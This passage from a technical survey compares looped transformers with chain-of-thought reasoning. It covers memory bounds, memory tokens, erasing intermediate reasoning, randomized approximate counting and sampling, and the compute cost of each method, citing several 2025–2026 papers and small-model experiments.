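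| Design | Persistent memory | Bits in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed loop | s·d·p | 8,192 |
| Full-sequence loop | n·d·p | 1,024,000 |
| Chain-of-thought | l·log2(vocabulary) | about 15,600 |

The ordinary loop stores about 66 times as much as the written chain, which would need about 65,600 tokens to match it. Only the compressed loop is short of memory, and the chain stores more than it does from the 525th token onward. The chain has the advantage of growing with each token, while a loop's state has a fixed size from the start. A developer can enlarge a full-sequence loop's state with padding, which counts towards n.

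These figures measure information, not the memory the hardware needs. A key-value cache is far larger than the text it comes from, but the model could recompute it as long as the text is available. Looping makes the cache larger still. *Looped Latent Attention* (2026) points out that a model running 24 layers four times stores as large a cache as a 96-layer decoder, although it has the weights of only 24 layers. With full keys and values of 2,048 numbers each, at 16 bits per number, the cache takes about 6.3 million bits per token, compared with about 16 bits for the token itself.

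### Why running longer adds no memory

Zhang proved that an ordinary program can simulate a compressed loop using memory on the order of

s·d·p + log n + log T,

where T is the number of loops. The program simply runs the loop. To update a slot, it reads through the input three times. The first pass finds the highest attention score, the second adds up the attention weights, and the third adds up the weighted values. It stores only these running results and recomputes each key and value when it needs them. Because slots may attend to one another, the program writes the new slots into a second copy and keeps the old ones until the update is complete. It also needs log n bits to keep its place in the input and log T bits to count the loops.

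Going from a thousand loops to a million therefore adds ten bits to the counter and none to the slots. The extra loops can still be useful, since the model can reread the input and improve what it has stored. But a state of M bits has only 2^M possible values, so a ten-bit state must repeat within 1,024 loops, and from then on the model cycles through the same states.

The separation from chain-of-thought on P-complete tasks follows from this bound. Suppose a compressed loop has polylogarithmic memory and runs for polynomially many iterations. The program simulating it also needs only polylogarithmic memory. If the loop could solve a P-complete task, the program could solve every problem in P with polylogarithmic memory by translating it into that task. The translated input may be too long to store, but the program can recompute any bit of it when needed.

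Zhang assumes that this is false, meaning that some problems in P need more than polylogarithmic memory. This rules out such a loop, but not a chain-of-thought of polynomial length. The assumption is standard but was unproved when the paper appeared in June 2026. OpenAI's models have since settled many open problems in the field. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) mentions one of these results, a proof that random choices do not extend what a program with logarithmic memory can compute. That proof does not settle Zhang's assumption.

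The theorem does not apply to full-sequence loops. Simulating one in the same way takes n·d·p bits, which is far more than polylogarithmic, so no contradiction arises. Saunshi and colleagues showed that, with enough dummy positions, these loops can solve P-complete tasks by imitating written steps. The theorem is a reason for caution about models that compress their recurrent state into a few vectors, not about looping in general. Sharing one cache across all loops does not by itself make a model compressed, because the cache still grows with the context.

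### Following several paths at once

Zhang also trained small models on a task with an adjustable memory load. Each of 16 cells points to one cell. The model receives k starting cells, follows four pointers from each, and must name all k end cells after its last loop. The compressed models had 1 to 16 slots of width 64 and ran for 16 loops. A full-sequence loop served as a control. The table gives the average accuracy over ten training runs, where an answer counts as correct only if all k end cells are right.

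| Paths (k) | 1 slot | 2 slots | 4 slots | 8 slots | 16 slots | Full-sequence loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 93% | 94% | 88% | 84% | 94% |
| 2 | 13% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| 4 | 3% | 5% | 100% | 100% | 54% | 100% |
| 8 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 4% | 54% | 100% |

Models with fewer slots than paths failed every time. With eight paths and four slots, for example, all ten runs scored 1% or 2%. But having as many slots as paths was not always enough. With eight of each, every run scored 4% or 5%, and with 16 slots the runs ranged from 11% to 99%. Even with one path and one slot, six runs scored at least 86% and the other four at most 43%. Zhang attributes such splits to training, in which models sometimes fail to learn how to route information through the slots.

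The theorem can't explain the failures with too few slots, though they resemble what it predicts. Naming one of 16 cells takes 4 bits, so eight paths need 32 bits. A single slot of 64 numbers holds 1,024 bits even at 16 bits per number. The models had more than enough bits but seem to have lacked separate places to store intermediate results. Zhang accordingly describes the slots in this experiment as registers rather than as a budget of bits.

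The last two columns also suggest that the arrangement of memory matters. With 16 slots and 16 cells, the two designs carry the same number of vectors, but on eight paths the full-sequence loop averages 100% and the other design 54%. The full-sequence loop may learn the task more easily because it has a position for each cell.

The experiment also does not test the theorem's main point. Every model ran for 16 loops, so the results do not show whether more loops could make up for missing slots. No model wrote a chain-of-thought either.

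A second experiment tested associative recall, in which the model reads N pairs of symbols and then has to give the partner of each of four symbols. The main model used gated linear attention, which compresses everything read so far into a fixed-size state. The size here was proportional to a number m. Zhang ran each setting five times and recorded the smallest m that reached 90% accuracy.

| Pairs | Median m needed | Range over five runs |
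|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 4–16 |
| 16 | 32 | 16–64 |
| 24 | 64 | 32–128 |

Ordinary attention, which can look back at every pair, was almost perfect throughout. Linear attention without gates reached 98% on eight pairs but only 11% on 16, whatever the size of its state. So the state's update rule mattered as well as its size.

This supports the general idea that a heavier load needs a larger state, but it is indirect evidence about looping because the recurrence here runs along the sequence, not through repeated layers. Even the smallest state again had more than enough bits. It held about 500 numbers, while 24 pairs drawn from 64 possible symbols contain at most 288 bits. An experiment that tests the theorem itself would need to use states too small to hold the required bits and vary the number of loops.

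### Memory tokens for Sudoku

A developer can also give a full-sequence loop a few extra positions, called memory tokens, as shared workspace. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (Sapunov, 2026) tests this on very hard Sudoku puzzles with 17 to 24 filled cells. The model loops a single layer up to 18 times over the 81 cells and the memory tokens. The memory tokens start as the same learned vectors for every puzzle and change with each loop. The scores are the share of puzzles solved completely in three training runs.

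| Memory tokens | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 55.8% | 5.4% |
| 8 | 56.6% | 57.7% | 57.9% |
| 16 | 57.7% | 56.5% | 56.6% |
| 32 | 57.4% | 57.4% | 54.4% |
| 64 | 56.7% | 54.9% | 4.5% |

The jump between zero and eight tokens resembles the threshold in the pointer task. But this model also carries a vector for each of the 81 cells, so it is not a compressed loop. Eight more vectors increase its memory by only a tenth, which hardly explains a rise from 2.5% to 57%. It seems more likely that the model needs somewhere to store information that belongs to no particular cell. In one trained model, some attention heads drew heavily on the memory tokens, while others did not use them and passed information between cells in the same column or box.

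Sapunov cautions that only this very simple design needs memory tokens. A model called TRM solves up to 87% of puzzles of the same kind without them, though it carries two other sets of vectors from loop to loop.

Memory could partly replace loops. When training penalized extra loops, the average number of loops fell from 11.6 with 8 memory tokens to 10.3 with 32, at about the same accuracy, and to 8.3 with 64, with accuracy two points lower. These figures come from one run each. Total work rose by about 16% from 8 to 64 tokens because each loop had more positions to process.

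Extra loops also helped when the memory stayed the same. One model trained with at most 18 loops solved 52% of the puzzles after 18 loops and 66% after 36. Its accuracy fell slightly beyond 36 loops.

*Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (Frey, Shomali and colleagues, 2026) adds memory banks to a 12-layer language model, with 1,024 learned entries in each layer and another 512 that all layers share. The entries stay fixed after training, so they can store knowledge but not intermediate results. Under Zhang's accounting, they add nothing to persistent memory.

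The models had about 200 million parameters, and each layer could loop up to three times. Frey and colleagues measured performance on mathematics by how many bits per byte the model needed to encode the correct answer, where lower is better.

| Model | Mathematics (bits per byte) | Commonsense accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, no loops | 2.163 | 47.7% |
| Up to three loops per layer | 1.687 | 50.1% |
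| Loops and memory banks, best setting | 1.616 | 51.1% |
| 36 layers, no loops | 1.801 | 52.3% |

Looping helped most on mathematics, where it beat a model with three times as many layers. The deeper model stayed ahead on commonsense questions, presumably because it has more weights to store facts in. The banks narrowed that gap in only one of three settings for how open they were at the start of training. In the other two, commonsense accuracy was lower with the banks than with loops alone.

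### Overwriting and keeping

Because a plain loop overwrites its hidden states, the same vector has to store old results and serve as the input for the next computation. Song, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *StateLoop*, gave each token a second vector just for storage. After each loop, the model updates every number in it by

new value = g · old value + (1 − g) · latest result,

where a learned gate sets g between 0 and 1. If g stays at 0.9, a stored value still has 48% of its weight after seven loops.

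One experiment compared the perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, of language models with about 410 million parameters and seven loops. The plain loop had a perplexity of 9.34. Adding the second vector but clearing it before every update lowered it to 9.25, and keeping the vector's contents lowered it to 9.04, so about two thirds of the improvement came from keeping old results. The total improvement over the plain loop grew from about 0.14 with three loops to 0.30 with seven.

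The stored values still had to change during the computation. When Song and colleagues froze a trained model's second vector after its third update, perplexity doubled to 18.41.

Another way to keep information is to recompute it. Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, receives the encoded input again in every loop. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) traced content that appeared by the second or third loop and stayed until the sixteenth. The model was continually recomputing this content from the input, and without a refresh it did not last even one more loop. This method works for anything the model can derive quickly from the question, but a result that took many loops to reach would be much harder to preserve this way.

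### Chains that erase finished parts

Chain-of-thought, by contrast, keeps every intermediate result, including those it no longer needs. In the edit-distance example, the text grows to a million cells, although only about 1,000 are needed at any time.

In *PENCIL*, Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) train a model to mark working it no longer needs. One special token opens a subtask, a second separates the working from the answer, and a third closes the subtask. The system then deletes the working and the markers, leaving only the answer. To calculate 2 · (3 + 4) + 5 · 6, the model could open a subtask, write "3 + 4 = 7, 2 · 7 = 14" and give 14 as the answer. Only 14 would remain. After doing the same for 5 · 6, it would add 14 and 30. Subtasks can contain further subtasks, like nested function calls in a program.

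With this rule, a transformer can simulate a computation of T steps and S memory cells by writing on the order of T tokens, while keeping the text in view to the order of S tokens. The timing of the deletions matters. Suppose the current state takes 100 tokens to write and the computation has 10,000 steps. Summarizing after every step would add a million tokens. If the model instead summarizes after every 100 new tokens, it needs only 100 summaries, which add 10,000 tokens, and the text in view never exceeds about 300 tokens.

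Erasing intermediate results saves memory but doesn't reduce the number of sequential steps. It saves the most memory in searches that try many possibilities and can discard each failed attempt. In one test, the model tried both values of each variable to decide whether a logical formula with "for all" and "there exists" was true. With ten variables, erasing cut the longest text from 151,661 tokens to 649.

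On Einstein's puzzle, which asks who owns the fish given clues about five houses, a model with 25 million parameters got 97% right with erasing and 25% with an ordinary chain of thought. But the ordinary chains could reach about 151,000 tokens and the model's context window held only 2,048, so the result mainly shows what happens when the reasoning does not fit.

*PENCIL* is an example of a more general rule. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that when a transformer's weights and numbers have a fixed total size, the length of text it can attend to determines how much memory its computations can use, however long they run. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) reach a similar result for softmax attention and rounded numbers, with models that grow slowly as the task needs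 more memory. They also trained small models to solve very hard Sudokus by systematic search. Models that regularly replaced their text with a summary succeeded reliably, while models of the same size using ordinary chain-of-thought failed once the text grew too long. Larger models handled long text better, but raising the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference.

Erasing intermediate work is riskier in ordinary language, where it is less clear which details will matter later. In *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning*, Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) had models summarize each step and then delete the working. This cut the context by 85% on average, but performance on mathematical tasks dropped by 8.67%.

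*MEMENTO* (2026) reports a smaller saving with accuracy largely intact, in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. These models also summarize each block of reasoning and then stop attending to the block, which cuts the peak cache size to between a third and a half. But the model computes each summary's cached keys and values while it can still attend to the full block, so they retain some information from the deleted reasoning. The model therefore couldn't rebuild its cache from the remaining text, and counting tokens underestimates how much information it stores.

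## Approximate counting and sampling

A looped transformer can imitate any chain-of-thought that always continues with the most likely token. But language models often draw each token at random from the predicted distribution (stochastic decoding), so each written step can record a random choice for later steps to use. An ordinary looped model makes no random choices between loops. A developer should therefore check whether the best known method for the task makes random choices.

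Many of the best methods for estimating how many solutions a problem has rely on random choices, as does any method for drawing one of the solutions at random. The usual methods for edit distance and circuit evaluation are deterministic.

### Estimating a count

Consider the formula

(x1 and x2) or (x2 and x3),

where each variable is 1 (true) or 0 (false). It is in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which means that "and" joins the conditions within each clause and "or" joins the clauses. A solution is an assignment of values to all the variables that satisfies at least one clause. Finding one solution is easy, because any clause that doesn't contradict itself provides one. Counting them all is much harder, because the clauses can overlap in complicated ways.

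For many purposes an estimate is enough. A fully polynomial-time randomized approximation scheme (FPRAS) takes an input x, an error limit ε and a failure limit δ. If the true count is N, its estimate N' must satisfy

Pr[ (1 − ε)·N ≤ N' ≤ (1 + ε)·N ] ≥ 1 − δ,

and its running time must be polynomial in the length of x, 1/ε and log(1/δ). A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) makes no random choices and must always stay within the error limit, in time polynomial in the length of x and 1/ε. For a true count of 1,000 and ε = 0.1, either scheme has to return a number between 900 and 1,100.

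*Lecture 11* (Rubinfeld and Dour, 2026) compares the difficulty of four counting problems. In the table, "fast" means polynomial time and "hard" means no polynomial-time method exists under the usual conjectures.

| What to count | Does at least one exist? | Exact count | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions of a formula that joins "or" clauses with "and" | hard | hard | hard |
| Solutions of a DNF formula | fast | hard | fast, with random choices |
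| Perfect matchings in a bipartite graph | fast | hard | fast, with random choices |
| Spanning trees of a graph | fast | fast | fast |

Approximation doesn't help in the first row because the error is relative. If a formula has no solutions, the estimate must be exactly zero, so the scheme would also determine whether a solution exists. The last row needs no random choices because the number of spanning trees is the determinant of a matrix. Circuits of depth (log n)^2 can compute determinants, so this counting task suits a looped model. The randomness check matters for the two middle rows.

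### The Karp-Luby method on two clauses

The simplest way to estimate a count is to try random assignments and see what share are solutions. This works for the formula above, where 3 of the 8 assignments are solutions, but it fails when solutions are rare. If a formula has two clauses of 40 conditions each, at most one random assignment in about 550 billion satisfies it.

Karp and Luby solved this problem in 1983 by drawing only assignments that satisfy a clause, and later refined the method with Madras. *DNF Counting and Unreliability* (Oveis Gharan, 2026) explains that a clause with k conditions on n variables has 2^(n−k) solutions. Each clause in the example has 2^(3−2) = 2 solutions, so the counts sum to 4. This is one too many, because 111 satisfies both clauses.

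To correct for the overlap, each trial has three steps:

- Pick a clause, with probability proportional to its number of solutions.
- Set the clause's variables so that it is true, and choose the other variables at random.
- Keep the sample only if the assignment satisfies no earlier clause.

In the example, a trial has four equally likely results:

| Clause picked | Assignment drawn (x1 x2 x3) | Keep it? |
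|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | yes |
| 1 | 111 | yes |
| 2 | 011 | yes |
| 2 | 111 | no, because it also satisfies clause 1 |

On average, the method keeps three quarters of the samples, so the estimate is 4 × 3/4 = 3, which is correct. The share kept varies by chance, so the estimate is typically off by about 6% with 100 samples and 0.6% with 10,000.

With m clauses, the sum of the clause counts includes each solution at most m times, so the method keeps at least one sample in m on average. However rare the solutions are, on the order of (m/ε²)·log(1/δ) trials are enough. For the formula with two clauses of 40 conditions, the method keeps at least half of its samples on average.

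A chain-of-thought model can run a trial by writing down the clause, the assignment and the result of the check. It makes the random choices by sampling the tokens for the clause and the assignment.

### From counts to samples and back

A counting problem is self-reducible if fixing part of a solution leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. In the example, setting x1 = 1 leaves "x2 or (x2 and x3)", which has two solutions. Setting x1 = 0 leaves "x2 and x3", which has one, so the total is again three.

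In *Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution*, Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani (1986) proved that for self-reducible problems whose solutions are easy to check, any polynomial-time randomized method for approximate counting can be converted into one for nearly uniform sampling, and vice versa.

Suppose first that a program can count solutions. To draw one at random, it sets x1 = 1 with probability 2/3, because two of the three solutions have x1 = 1. It then sets x2 = 1, as every solution does. If x1 = 1, it chooses x3 by a fair coin flip; if x1 = 0, it must set x3 = 1. Each solution comes up with probability 1/3.

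Suppose instead that the program can only draw solutions at random. It finds that about 2/3 of them have x1 = 1. All of those have x2 = 1, and about half have x3 = 1. Multiplying 2/3 · 1 · 1/2 gives 1/3, the probability of drawing 111. Because all solutions are equally likely, the number of solutions is the inverse of this probability, 3.

Rubinfeld and Dour point out that at each variable, the program should follow the more common value. That value's share is at least one half, so a small absolute error in measuring it is also a small relative error, and the program never reaches a dead end with no solutions. The errors build up slowly as the shares multiply. With 100 variables and a target error of 10%, knowing each share to within 0.05 percentage points is enough.

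The same reasoning applies to a language model that writes solutions one token at a time. To write every solution equally often, the model must give each possible next token a probability equal to the fraction of the remaining solutions that have that token next, so predicting the next token is a counting problem.

### What sampled reasoning adds

Xu and Sato used this connection to prove an advantage for chain-of-thought. In their setup, both kinds of model sample the tokens of the final answer. Before each answer token, the chain-of-thought model also samples reasoning tokens, while the looped model runs loops with deterministic updates. The looped model can't use answer tokens as a source of extra randomness, because they all count as part of the answer.

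For chain-of-thought, the proof relies on a 2024 result by Nowak and colleagues about probabilistic Turing machines. Such a machine has two sets of rules and flips a coin at every step to decide which to follow. A chain-of-thought model can simulate the flip by giving two tokens a probability of one half each and sampling one, which records the result. Nowak and colleagues showed that this reproduces the machine's output distribution exactly, and takes polynomially many steps if the machine runs in polynomial time. A chain-of-thought model can therefore run any FPRAS.

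For loops, the proof is by contradiction. Suppose a looped model could compute every next-token probability with a small relative error in polynomially many loops. It computes these probabilities deterministically, so an ordinary deterministic program could do the same. The program could then follow one solution, multiply the probabilities along the way and invert the product, as in the calculation that gave 3 above. This would be an FPTAS, so no such looped model can exist if the counting problem has an FPRAS but no FPTAS.

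The theorem therefore assumes that at least one self-reducible counting problem has a randomized approximation scheme (FPRAS) but no deterministic one (FPTAS). DNF counting is a candidate, since it has an FPRAS and, according to Xu and Sato, no known FPTAS. Under this assumption, a transformer that samples a chain of thought of polynomial length can approximate some distributions that a looped transformer cannot approximate with any polynomial number of loops.

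The theorem also requires a single set of weights for all input lengths, while Xu and Sato's results on parallel tasks allow a different model for each length. If the theorem allowed this too, the advantage would disappear, because the designer could build the coin flips into the weights. An FPRAS can reduce its failure probability to below 2^(−n) in polynomial time. There are only 2^n inputs of n bits, so for a given accuracy, at least one sequence of coin flips must give a good answer for all of them. Xu and Sato's 2025 paper used this idea, known as Adleman's theorem, to remove the randomness from a parallel method for bipartite matching. Merrill and Sabharwal proved the advantage of loops on parallel tasks for a single set of weights, so it doesn't have this weakness.

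### Chains that are only sometimes right

Exact simulation is a high standard for a trained model. In 2025, Xu and Sato also considered a weaker model whose reasoning leads to a good next-token distribution only slightly more than half the time. The remedy is self-consistency, which combines several independent chains. For each possible token, one takes the median of the probabilities that the chains give it. If a share 1/2 + γ of the chains is good and the vocabulary has V tokens, the result is reliable with probability 1 − δ after

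T ≥ (2/γ²) · ln(V/δ)

chains. If 60% of chains are good, V = 2 and δ = 1%, the bound is about 1,060 chains for each answer token.

They then showed that such a model can sample solutions nearly uniformly, but the proof requires extremely accurate training. The permitted loss shrinks with the square of the number of solutions, so a problem with a million solutions, each 20 tokens long, needs a loss below about 10^(−15).

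The definition is also flawed because it limits the cross-entropy, which can't fall below the entropy of the target distribution. Even a perfect prediction of x1 in the example, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, has a cross-entropy of 0.64 nats. The condition makes sense only as a limit on the excess over this minimum. The result supports combining many chains, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces chains accurate enough to sample from large solution sets.

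### An assumption that many theorists doubt

Xu and Sato call their assumption about FPTAS and FPRAS standard, but it conflicts with a common conjecture about randomness. BPP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can decide using coin flips, with an error probability of at most one third. Many theorists expect BPP to equal P, which would mean that every problem in BPP can also be decided in polynomial time without coin flips. One reason is that the equality follows if some problem solvable in exponential time requires circuits of exponential size, which seems plausible.

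Goldreich (2010) proved in *In a World of P=BPP* that if BPP equals P, every function with an FPRAS also has an FPTAS. The result uses the promise-problem versions of BPP and P, in which a program has to be right only on clear yes-cases and clear no-cases and may answer anything in between.

The proof turns a randomized scheme into a deterministic one by finding good coin flips one at a time. Suppose the scheme flips m coins, and a second randomized procedure checks whether its estimate is close enough. Before any flips are chosen, the probability that the scheme finds a good estimate and the check accepts it is at least 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

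The program tests whether this probability stays nearly as high if the first coin is fixed at 0. If so, it fixes the coin at 0, and otherwise at 1. A randomized program could do this test by running many trials, so if BPP equals P, a deterministic program can do it too. The program then fixes the remaining coins one at a time in the same way. Each decision lowers the guaranteed probability by at most 1/(25m), so it is still above 0.4 when all m coins are fixed. The check accepts a bad estimate with probability at most 1/3, so the estimate these coins produce must be good.

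Xu and Sato's assumption therefore implies that BPP and P differ for promise problems. This makes their theorem weaker evidence than the separation in favor of loops, which rests on conjectures that most theorists accept.

If BPP equals P, looped transformers would match chain-of-thought on sampling as well as counting. The looped model in the theorem draws its answer tokens at random, so it could compute the counts deterministically, using enough loops and padding, and then use them to draw each token with the right probability. The random draws are necessary because, as Goldreich notes, no deterministic program can draw a solution uniformly at random.

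Even if the equality holds, though, the deterministic scheme may not be practical. Goldreich's result guarantees only that it runs in polynomial time, and the polynomial could be much larger than the randomized scheme's. A developer who needs to count DNF solutions today has a simple randomized method, and a proof that a deterministic one exists would not make it the best available. So the randomness check remains useful even if the theorem's assumption is false, as long as it is applied to the best known method rather than the best possible one.

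### Giving the loop random bits

Xu and Sato's proof also requires every hidden update to be deterministic, which is a design choice that a developer can change. A randomized algorithm that flips r coins is equivalent to a deterministic algorithm that receives r random bits as extra input. A developer could generate these bits with an ordinary random number generator and put them in the padding. Since polynomially many loops with enough padding can carry out any polynomial-time computation, the looped model could run any FPRAS. Chain-of-thought would lose the advantage it has in the theorem, whether or not BPP equals P.

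For DNF counting, random bits could even give looped transformers an advantage over chain-of-thought. The Karp-Luby trials are independent, and constant-depth threshold circuits can pick the clauses, fill in the assignments, check them and count the samples kept. A transformer with enough padding could therefore, in principle, process all the trials in a single pass. A chain-of-thought model has to write each trial token by token. It can run the trials in parallel as separate chains, but then something outside the model has to combine the results.

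Other randomized methods are harder to run in parallel. A common way to draw a random colouring of a graph is to start from any valid colouring and make many random changes to it. Each change must be valid for the colouring left by the previous one, so random bits alone would not reduce the number of loops.

Some latent-reasoning models already draw their hidden states at random, though their designers wanted broader exploration, not better counting. These models use continuous thoughts instead of loops:

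- In soft thinking, the model passes on a mixture of possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) reports that models mostly follow the most likely token in the mixture and soon drop the others. Adding controlled random noise improved their reasoning.
- *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) draws several tokens at each step and merges them into one vector. When the model is confident, the draws mostly agree, and when it is uncertain, the vector carries several options.
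- *Deep Thinking by Markov Chain of Continuous Thoughts* (2025) has the model compute a probability distribution over the next thought, because a deterministic update is poorly suited to problems with many different solutions.

Xu and Sato's impossibility result doesn't apply to any of these models. To run a randomized algorithm, however, a model must also keep each random value intact until a later step uses it. A value written as a token stays intact automatically, but one stored in a vector that blends several tokens may not.

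Diffusion language models can randomly draw the tokens for many masked positions in a single step, so they could in principle write a block of coin flips in one step and use them in the next. Xu and Sato suggest extending their analysis to these models. They classify the existing theory as deterministic, both Svete and Sabharwal's work on diffusion models and Gozeten and colleagues' work on continuous thoughts, so it doesn't settle what random choices would add.

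### Counting DNF solutions in trained models

Xu and Sato trained small models on two tasks and interpreted the results as support for their theorem. The first task was DNF counting on random formulas whose clauses all had the same number of conditions.

The chain-of-thought model learned to write single Karp-Luby trials. Each training text contained a formula, a randomly drawn clause, a full assignment and the result of the check. At test time, the model ran many independent trials, which Xu and Sato combined into an estimate. They plotted relative error against the total tokens written for chain-of-thought and against the number of loops for the looped model.

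This comparison favors chain-of-thought in several ways. The chain-of-thought model's training texts spelled out a correct algorithm, and the researchers did the final averaging. Averaging more trials reliably reduces error, while more loops help only if the model has learned to use them. The looped model trained on a fixed set of 100,000 examples, while the chain-of-thought model received newly generated ones throughout training. The largest looped setting, with 1,000 loops, also used batches of 32 examples instead of 256, so it processed an eighth as many examples over the same 10,000 training updates.

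The theorem may not predict an advantage on this task. *A Note on Approximate Counting for k-DNF* (Trevisan, 2004) describes a deterministic algorithm for formulas whose clauses have at most k conditions. For constant k, it estimates the fraction of satisfying assignments in time linear in the formula's length and polynomial in 1/error.

Trevisan's error limit is absolute, but for short clauses it converts easily to a relative one. A single clause with three conditions covers one eighth of all assignments, so the true share of satisfying assignments is at least 0.125, and an absolute error of 0.0125 is a relative error of at most 10%. Formulas with a fixed clause length therefore have an FPTAS, which a looped model could in principle run. The algorithm's running time grows extremely fast with clause length, so a harder test for loops would use clauses that grow longer with the number of variables.

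### Colouring a graph with three vertices

The second task was to sample a random graph colouring in which no two vertices joined by an edge have the same colour. The graph had n = 3 vertices, and k = 5 colours were available. Such a graph has between 60 and 125 valid colourings, depending on its edges.

Xu and Sato generated the training data by a random walk. The walk starts from a valid colouring, and each step picks a vertex and a colour at random. The step recolours the vertex if the result is still valid and otherwise changes nothing. For example, if three connected vertices have colours 1, 2 and 3, the walk can change the first vertex to colour 4 but not to colour 2. After enough steps, every valid colouring is nearly equally likely. This happens quickly if the number of colours is at least 2Δ + 1, where Δ is the largest number of edges at any vertex. With three vertices, Δ is at most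 2, so five colours are enough.

Xu and Sato trained only the chain-of-thought model on the history of the walk, including every proposal and whether it was accepted. They trained the looped model on the graph, the starting colouring and the final colouring. They then drew 50,000 colourings from the chain-of-thought model and 10,000 from the looped one, and measured how far each set was from uniform. The chain-of-thought model's set was closer to uniform, while the looped model produced a smaller group of colourings too often.

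The measure was total variation distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. Chance variation also raises the distance, especially in smaller samples. If the graph has two edges, it has 80 valid colourings, and a perfect sampler would score about 0.016 with 50,000 samples and about 0.036 with 10,000. The looped model's smaller sample puts it at a small disadvantage, but doesn't explain why its samples were concentrated on fewer colourings. In 10,000 draws, a perfect sampler would produce each colouring about 125 times, give or take about 11.

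The concentration must come from training, because a looped model can easily represent the right distribution for such a small graph. Suppose the two edges join a middle vertex to two end vertices, and the model colours the middle vertex last. Once the first end has a colour, the middle has four possible colours if the other end matches the first and three if it doesn't. The matching colour should therefore have a probability of 4/16, and each of the other four colours 3/16. A model could store these probabilities in its weights, without making random choices between loops.

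The experiment therefore shows that training on the steps of a random walk helped a model sample evenly, but it can't separate the effect of written steps from that of the extra training data. A fairer test would give the looped model the walk's random proposals in its padding and train it on the same accepted and rejected changes. It would also need graphs with too many colourings to memorize, because the theorem's prediction is about how the two methods scale.

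## Comparing the two methods in small trained models

The theorems describe how many loops or written steps a task should need. Training small models shows whether they can learn to solve the task in about that many. But a loop and a written step take different amounts of compute, and chain-of-thought models usually train on worked solutions that looped models don't see, so experimenters have to decide what to hold equal before comparing accuracies.

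### Counting the cost

Suppose a looped model runs six loops over a 100-token input. A chain-of-thought model with the same layers reads the same input, writes 64 tokens and then answers. If a position-pass means running the layers once at one position, the looped model does 6 × 100 = 600 position-passes in six sequential rounds. The chain-of-thought model reads the input in one round of 100 position-passes. Each written token then takes another round, which the cache reduces to one position-pass.

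| | Six loops | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential rounds | 6 | 65 |
| Position-passes | 600 | 164 |
| Attention scores per head and layer | 60,000 | 13,530 |

The last row assumes that each position attends to the whole input in the looped model, but only to itself and earlier positions in the chain-of-thought model.

Looping takes one-eleventh as many rounds here but almost four times as many position-passes. If both models were limited to 164 position-passes, the looped model could run only one loop. Experimenters should therefore compare the models at equal delay if they care about waiting time, or at equal arithmetic if they pay for processor time.

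Using the same block in both models makes their rounds comparable and keeps the number of parameters equal.

Supervision is harder to equalize. A written chain gives the model a training target for every token, while a looped model often has a target only for the final answer. A difference in accuracy may then come from the training data rather than the method, as in the graph-colouring experiment.

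### How long a loop takes

Xu and Sato claim that a loop and a written step take similar time. They did not measure this, but a rough calculation shows when it should hold.

An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, can do about 300 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and the model uses it for two operations per position, so the chip can process about 300 positions in the time it takes to read the weights once. A written step reads all the weights to process a single position, so a loop over 100 positions takes about as long as one written step. In the example, the six loops would take less than a tenth as long as the chain.

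Now suppose a server handles 32 such requests at once. A written step covers 32 positions, one per request, and takes no longer than before. A loop covers 3,200 positions and takes about 11 times as long as a written step. Six loops then take as long as 65 written steps, while the chain-of-thought model takes as long as 75, including about 11 for reading the inputs. The looped model is still faster, but it has lost most of its advantage. This estimate ignores attention and the time to read the cache, so a developer should still time both models on the intended hardware.

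### Four tasks with parallel solutions

Xu and Sato trained both kinds of model on four tasks with shallow computation graphs. Each hidden state had 256 numbers, and the block had two layers for permutations and one for the other tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Loops or written steps | Product of permutations (size 64) | Reachability (size 32) | Arithmetic (size 32/16) | Edit distance (size 32/16) |
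|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 loops | 0.8 | 80.8 | 43.7 | 57.3 |
| 4 loops | 0.8 | 95.8 | 99.4 | 72.9 |
| 6 loops | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 86.2 |
| 8 loops | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 90.7 |
| 8 steps | 0.8 | 81.0 | 47.3 | 76.5 |
| 16 steps | 0.8 | 81.4 | 47.6 | 80.9 |
| 32 steps | 100.0 | 88.2 | 48.2 | 87.5 |
| 64 steps | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.5 | 94.8 |

On permutations of five items, a random guess is right 1 time in 120, or 0.8%. The looped model does no better than chance with four loops but is perfect with six. This fits the pairing method, which needs six rounds for 64 permutations. Six loops of two layers make 12 layers, close to the 13 predicted by the line that Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their permutation experiment. Chain-of-thought accuracy also jumps from chance to perfect, between 16 and 32 steps. Because the table skips the values between four and six loops and between 16 and 32 steps,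 the true ratio of written steps to loops could be anywhere from about three to six.

The reachability scores need a different baseline. The graphs have 32 vertices and about 26 edges on average, so many vertices have no edges. A model that answers "connected" whenever both vertices have at least one edge would be right about 80% of the time, by a rough calculation. The models that scored about 81%, with two loops or with 8 or 16 written steps, may therefore not be searching the graph at all. Xu and Sato describe the task for directed graphs but generated undirected ones, for which reachability is easier in theory.

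The arithmetic task works modulo 3, so guessing gives about 33% accuracy. The looped transformer is almost perfect with four loops, while chain-of-thought reaches only 82.5% with 64 steps. For both arithmetic and reachability, Xu and Sato found that the number of loops needed for high accuracy grew roughly logarithmically with input size.

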